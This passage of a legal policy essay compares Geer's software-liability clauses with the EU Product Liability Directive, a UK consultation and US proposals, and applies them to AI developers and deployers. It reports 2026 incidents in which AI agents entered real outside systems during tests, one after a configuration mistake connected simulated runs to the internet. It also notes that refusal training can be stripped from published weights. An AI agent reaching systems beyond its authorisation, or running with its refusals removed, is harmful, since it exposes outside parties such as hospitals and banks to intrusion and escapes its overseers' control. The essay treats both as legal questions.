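The White House's cyber office, ONCD (2024), began by following law professors' work on possible frameworks and hosted a symposium for them in March 2024. The plan depended on Congress, and Musser was still discussing proposals in September 2025. By then President Trump had revoked or cut back parts of Biden's executive orders on cybersecurity. His administration released its own cyber strategy in March 2026, and the trade association BSA welcomed its focus on partnership between industry and government in *National Cyber Strategy Advances Security Through Harmonization* (2026).

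The bill of materials that Geer wanted under Clause 1, a smaller part of his scheme, made more progress. In 2021 Biden ordered federal agencies to develop rules under which their software suppliers would provide one. Choi thinks these lists help people find vulnerable components, but adds that few vendors produce them and that a list doesn't show whether the components are safe.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

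The European Union has gone much further. Directive 2024/2853 extends liability without fault to software (Council of the EU, 2024). According to the recitals reproduced by Lexaris, a legal information site, this applies whether the program is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. Software makers, including providers of AI systems, count as manufacturers. The claimant still has to show a defect and the harm it caused, but a court can presume either one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A vendor can't use its licence to exclude this liability.

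The directive covers death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. A parent whose backup program wipes the family photographs could therefore have a claim. But *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as liability for harm to consumers, so the 10,000 firms in the earlier example couldn't use it to recover their business losses. Geer's example of the infected USB key would probably fall outside it too, because stealing a credit card number or copying a design document doesn't destroy or corrupt the data. Clause 2, with its "whatever damage", covers a much broader range of harm.

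Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Taylor Wessing's analysis of the draft, *OSS and liability in light of the new Product Liability Directive*, explains that besides sales, commercial activity includes supplying software in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

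Geer would base liability on whether customers get the source code, while the EU bases it on whether the supplier is doing business. A company that sells open-source software would owe only a refund under Clause 1 but faces full liability in Europe. A hobbyist who gives away a closed program would face full liability under Clause 2 but is probably safe in Europe, because the directive applies only to products supplied commercially. Geer's own principle is that people who make money from a product should be responsible for it, and the European rule fits that principle better than his clauses do.

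A commercial vendor that sells a working program therefore can't avoid liability by including the source code. The directive's recitals do say that "mere source code" is information and not a product, so a company that sold only source code, and left customers to build the program themselves, might try to rely on that. The directive also lets courts order a vendor to disclose evidence in a form that people can understand, which helps claimants win their cases.

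The directive also differs from Geer's proposal on old software. Geer wanted vendors to open the code of products they had abandoned. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to provide security updates, as long as it controls the software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). This gives vendors a reason to keep repairing old products, but it doesn't give anyone else the means to take over.

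Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market from that date. Many states will be late. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the law firm could find no progress in the other five. The German parliament passed its law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky reported. A directive generally gives people rights against a private company only through national law, so consumers in late states may have to rely on the old rules for now.

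States also have some freedom over defences. Reed Smith reports that Germany will keep the rule that a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time, and that Finland will continue not to have it. The German rule resembles Dempsey's treatment of the most obscure flaws, although it wouldn't cover a flaw that was merely hard for one vendor to find.

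### The UK consultation

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for injuries and some property damage, but lawmakers wrote it with tangible products in mind. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on changing it. The provisional proposals on its *Product liability* page resemble the EU directive. Software and AI systems would count as products even if customers downloaded them, and people could claim for destroyed or corrupted data. Courts could presume a defect when proof was exceptionally difficult, though the vendor could rebut the presumption. The existing defences would remain, with changes to suit digital products.

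These proposals would adopt part of Clause 2, but none of the main ones would let a commercial vendor avoid liability by handing over its source code. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027. The Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year, and Parliament would then have to decide whether to act on them.

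## How far the argument applies to AI developers

Geer has talked about why AI systems are hard to test and debug, but he doesn't seem to have said whether their developers should be liable for harm. His remarks are relevant because his 2014 proposal assumes that customers can build a program from its source and that a court can recognise a defect.

### Random outputs and "source data"

In his late 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, Geer contrasted ordinary software, which should mostly give the same output for the same input, with generative AI, which is "stochastic all the way down": chance enters into everything it produces. He said that turning off the randomness would lose much of the value, but that keeping it makes debugging harder. Programmers usually track down a bug by making it happen again, which is hard when the same request gets a different answer each time. Geer also worried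 that a system could be changing constantly without its users noticing.

Geer doubted that his idea of introducing software gradually, as in clinical trials, would work for AI. He reasoned that no trial group could represent what happens when a product like ChatGPT reaches the whole world, so live use might be the only real test. He admitted that this "may erase what I've said in other situations".

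If Geer is right about testing, the choice between negligence and strict liability matters more. Someone harmed soon after a model's release might be unable to show that the developer was careless, because no earlier test would have revealed the problem. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay anyway if the claimant could prove a defect. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests would give 100 such answers a day if it handled ten million requests daily, yet each might come from a system working as its developer intended. A court would probably have to ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have made such answers rarer.

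Geer also thought that using AI to find flaws in ordinary software might help settle whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, finding and fixing them is worth the money, as long as vendors don't add new ones faster than the old ones are fixed. If they are dense, he considered the search a waste and would put the effort into recovering quickly. Vendor liability would have to depend on the answer, since there is little point in penalising a vendor for each unrepaired flaw if there will always be more.

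At the end of the interview, Geer announced an essay for early 2025 on how "we no longer have source code, but rather, we have source data". He had already published the idea with two colleagues from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group that studies the security of machine learning systems. *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* (McGraw, Geer and Figueroa, 2024) explains that programmers turn to machine learning when they know what result they want but not how to write a program that produces it. Training condenses a huge set of examples into the numbers that determine what the model does, so the model's quality depends mainly on the data.

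Careful software vendors keep their old source code and tools so they can rebuild an earlier version and find out what went wrong. McGraw and colleagues wanted similar practices for training data, which would require some openness about it. But companies that had shared large datasets stopped once ChatGPT became popular, and online platforms were restricting access to their users' writing. McGraw and colleagues compared these companies and platforms to settlers fencing off common land, and warned that the more tightly a developer holds its training data, the more its model becomes a black box that customers can only accept or refuse. Geer had made a similar complaint about closed software in 2014, but their article doesn't propose liability for AI developers.

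### What a developer would have to hand over

Geer hasn't applied the Kamp–Geer proposal to AI models, so how it would apply to them has to be inferred from its wording. Clause 1, the source-code option, depends on delivering buildable source code, so someone would first have to decide what counts as a model's source code.

A model's weights, the trained numbers that McGraw and colleagues describe, are one candidate for its source code. Developers of open-weight models publish them, usually without all the data and code used in training. There is a reasonable case for treating weights as source code. The GNU General Public License, a widely used open-source licence, defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes, and people who adapt a model usually start with its weights and train it a little more.

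Training produces a model's weights from data much as a compiler produces a working program from source code. A customer who has only the weights can run and adjust the model, but can't remove the examples that taught it something unwanted and retrain it from scratch. That would require the training data, the code that selected and cleaned it, the training program and its settings, and any human ratings the developer used later in training.

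A few developers could supply all this. McGraw and colleagues praise OLMo, an open language-model project, for releasing the data, tools and models from every step. Many others would refuse because they regard their data as a commercial advantage, and some may have no right to pass it on. Publishers such as the *New York Times* were already demanding payment for the use of their material.

Computing power is another cost. In 2024, McGraw and colleagues put the price of building a large language model from scratch at around $100 million. If the 10,000 firms in the earlier example shared the cost of rebuilding one such model, each would pay $10,000, fifty times the price of the $200 program they bought. They would also have to agree on what to leave out. Clause 1 doesn't specify who should pay for the computers, presumably because building an ordinary program costs very little.

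If a legislature counted source as buildable only when an ordinary customer could afford to build it, no developer of a large model could use Clause 1. If the legislature ignored the cost, a developer could limit its liability by delivering material that almost none of its customers could use. That would make Ganssle's objection, that most people can do nothing with source code, much stronger. Clause 1 might still work for small, specialised models, which McGraw and colleagues think would serve many users better.

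### Inspecting and disabling a model

Even a customer with every file would have trouble finding out what a model might do. People can't read the weights as they would read source code. McGraw and colleagues warn that the individual numbers have an effect but no meaning, so nobody should draw conclusions from their relative size. The training data is readable, but it can run to trillions of items, and they doubt that anyone could ever clean a collection that large.

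Disabling is easier in some cases. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks rather than only answering questions, combines a model with ordinary software that lets it send email, run programs or spend money. A firm that uses an agent to process invoices but doesn't trust it with payments can remove the payment function. This is what Geer had in mind, and the firm can do it without the model's weights. But if the model misreads one invoice in a thousand, the firm has no piece of code to remove. It could train the model further, but this might not fix the fault in every situation and could create new faults.

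Clause 1 suits the software around a model better than the model itself. A law could require developers to let customers switch off each tool an agent uses, but that requirement alone wouldn't justify limiting the developer's liability for what the model does with the remaining tools.

### Published weights and harm to outsiders

The right to disable also creates a danger with AI models that Geer didn't have to consider with accounting programs. Developers train many models to refuse to help with crimes, and anyone who has the weights can try to train that refusal away. The people it protected are mostly strangers to whoever removes it.

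Suppose someone does this to a free open-weight model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. If weights count as source code, Clause 1 limits the developer's liability to a refund, which for a free model is nothing. If they don't, Clause 2 makes the developer liable only for damage from normal use, and the developer would surely argue that this isn't normal use. The hospital might then have a claim only against the attacker, whom it may never find.

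Publishing the weights is a poor reason to deny the hospital a claim. Like the people deleting Alice's spam, the hospital never chose the product and could not disable any of it. Publication also makes harm harder for the developer to prevent. The developer can watch for misuse and cut off customers when the model runs on its own computers, but not when other people run their own copies, and it can't get the weights back.

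Making the developer pay for every such crime would go too far. The attacker might have managed just as well with a different model, and researchers need open models to study how these systems work. Negligence seems the better test for misuse by others. A court could ask whether the developer checked for foreseeable misuse before publishing the model, and whether the model gave the attacker much help that wasn't available elsewhere. For volunteers and universities, the court could apply one of the more lenient standards that Choi proposed for people who donate code.

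### Lawsuits instead of rules

The American debate in 2026 has mostly been about agents that do harm without anyone asking them to. Several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests, and OpenAI's agents reached US government websites. In four cases that Anthropic described in September, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

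The Trump administration responded by supporting liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify what would happen if they failed to.

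Geer also prefers lawsuits to a licensing office. But he wanted to change the law that the administration is relying on, because it lets vendors disclaim responsibility and rarely makes them pay for purely financial losses. Legal experts have also noted that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anybody being legally responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

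The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports liability but objects to people using it as an argument against regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he contends that liability is pointless without rules suited to AI. "Pointless" is too strong, since courts have often applied old principles to new products. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the developer is worth. Some senators were considering a mixture of the two approaches. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

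On 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, chaired a hearing on hacking by AI agents. He compared them to any other product and said that if a recklessly made agent shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room, its makers should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans present were more concerned about falling behind China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that the common law was flexible enough to deal with AI in civil courts, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

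Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, so a developer that made an honest but bad mistake in setting up a test might escape liability under a recklessness standard.

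A draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would go further by making developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That would help people like Felten's spam recipients, who are harmed by a product they never bought. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

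Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, has been wary of leaving these decisions to tort law. He worries that judges and juries would set standards one case at a time, after the harm, so developers couldn't know beforehand how much care was enough. In a 2025 paper on private governance of advanced AI, he proposed that government-supervised private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse.

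Ball is right that uncertainty does harm, and the harm is greater for a technology whose developers can't fully test it in advance. But his solution has the same weakness as other safe harbours. If a certified developer releases a dangerous model, the victims of its misuse lose their claim, and the certifier's mistake harms them more than it harms the developer. His solution would also need the kind of supervising office that Geer hoped to avoid.

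### Developer or deployer

It is easiest to decide who should pay when a model causes harm during the developer's own tests, because nobody else is using it. The decision is harder when another company deploys the model, because the developer trained it but the deployer chose its task and what it could access.

In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) would start with whoever deploys an AI agent. He argues that the law should treat the agent as acting for that person or organisation, as it would a human agent. Air Canada lost a case in 2024 after arguing that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Schneier points out that if companies could blame the AI, they would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with AI systems to avoid responsibility for mistakes. He accepts that liability could end many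 current uses of agents.

Under his rule, the injured person has someone to sue without first having to work out which company caused the error. The rule leaves open whether the deployer can then recover the money from the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, says developers use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller businesses that can barely test or fix the underlying model. These contracts serve much the same purpose as the software disclaimers Geer complained about. If courts enforce them, a small deployer could end up paying for a fault that only the developer could have prevented. The institute's model bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, partly because victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

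The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, puts more of the burden on developers, who could face claims including defective design and failure to warn. A deployer could ask the court to be dropped from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee writes in a summary that a deployer would become liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system.

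This seems a sensible division, and it would make someone who trained away a model's refusals liable. But it could discourage the self-protection that Geer wanted. Disabling a risky function might count as a substantial modification, which would make the firm that did it liable for the system. Lawmakers could avoid this by making deployers responsible only for harm that their changes made more likely.

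### Germany and the European Union

A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google was liable for the AI-written summaries above its search results. Google both developed and deployed the system, so the court didn't have to divide responsibility between two companies. Schneier reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

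The ruling concerns false statements, not insecure code, and a higher court may overturn it. But its reasoning fits poorly with Clause 1, which reduces a vendor's liability because customers have the means to check its work. If Google is still responsible for a summary that users can check with a few minutes of reading, it is hard to see why publishing weights should excuse a developer when almost no one can check a model.

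The amount at stake could be very large. Schneier cites tests that found errors in about 10% of the summaries and calculates that, at five trillion searches a year, Google would produce 16,000 wrong ones every second. The real number must be lower, because the calculation assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors do no harm, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

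The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. The EU's new product liability rules cover AI systems, though mainly for harm to consumers. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. Parliament's centrist groups disagree about bringing AI liability rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who wants them back as arguing that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

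Supporters of a new law can cite the recent incidents, because the product liability directive applies to products that have reached the market and probably wouldn't help a company if an unreleased model entered its systems during a test. Geer's clauses have a similar gap, because they set out what a vendor owes for software it supplies to others, and a developer testing its own model hasn't supplied it to anyone.
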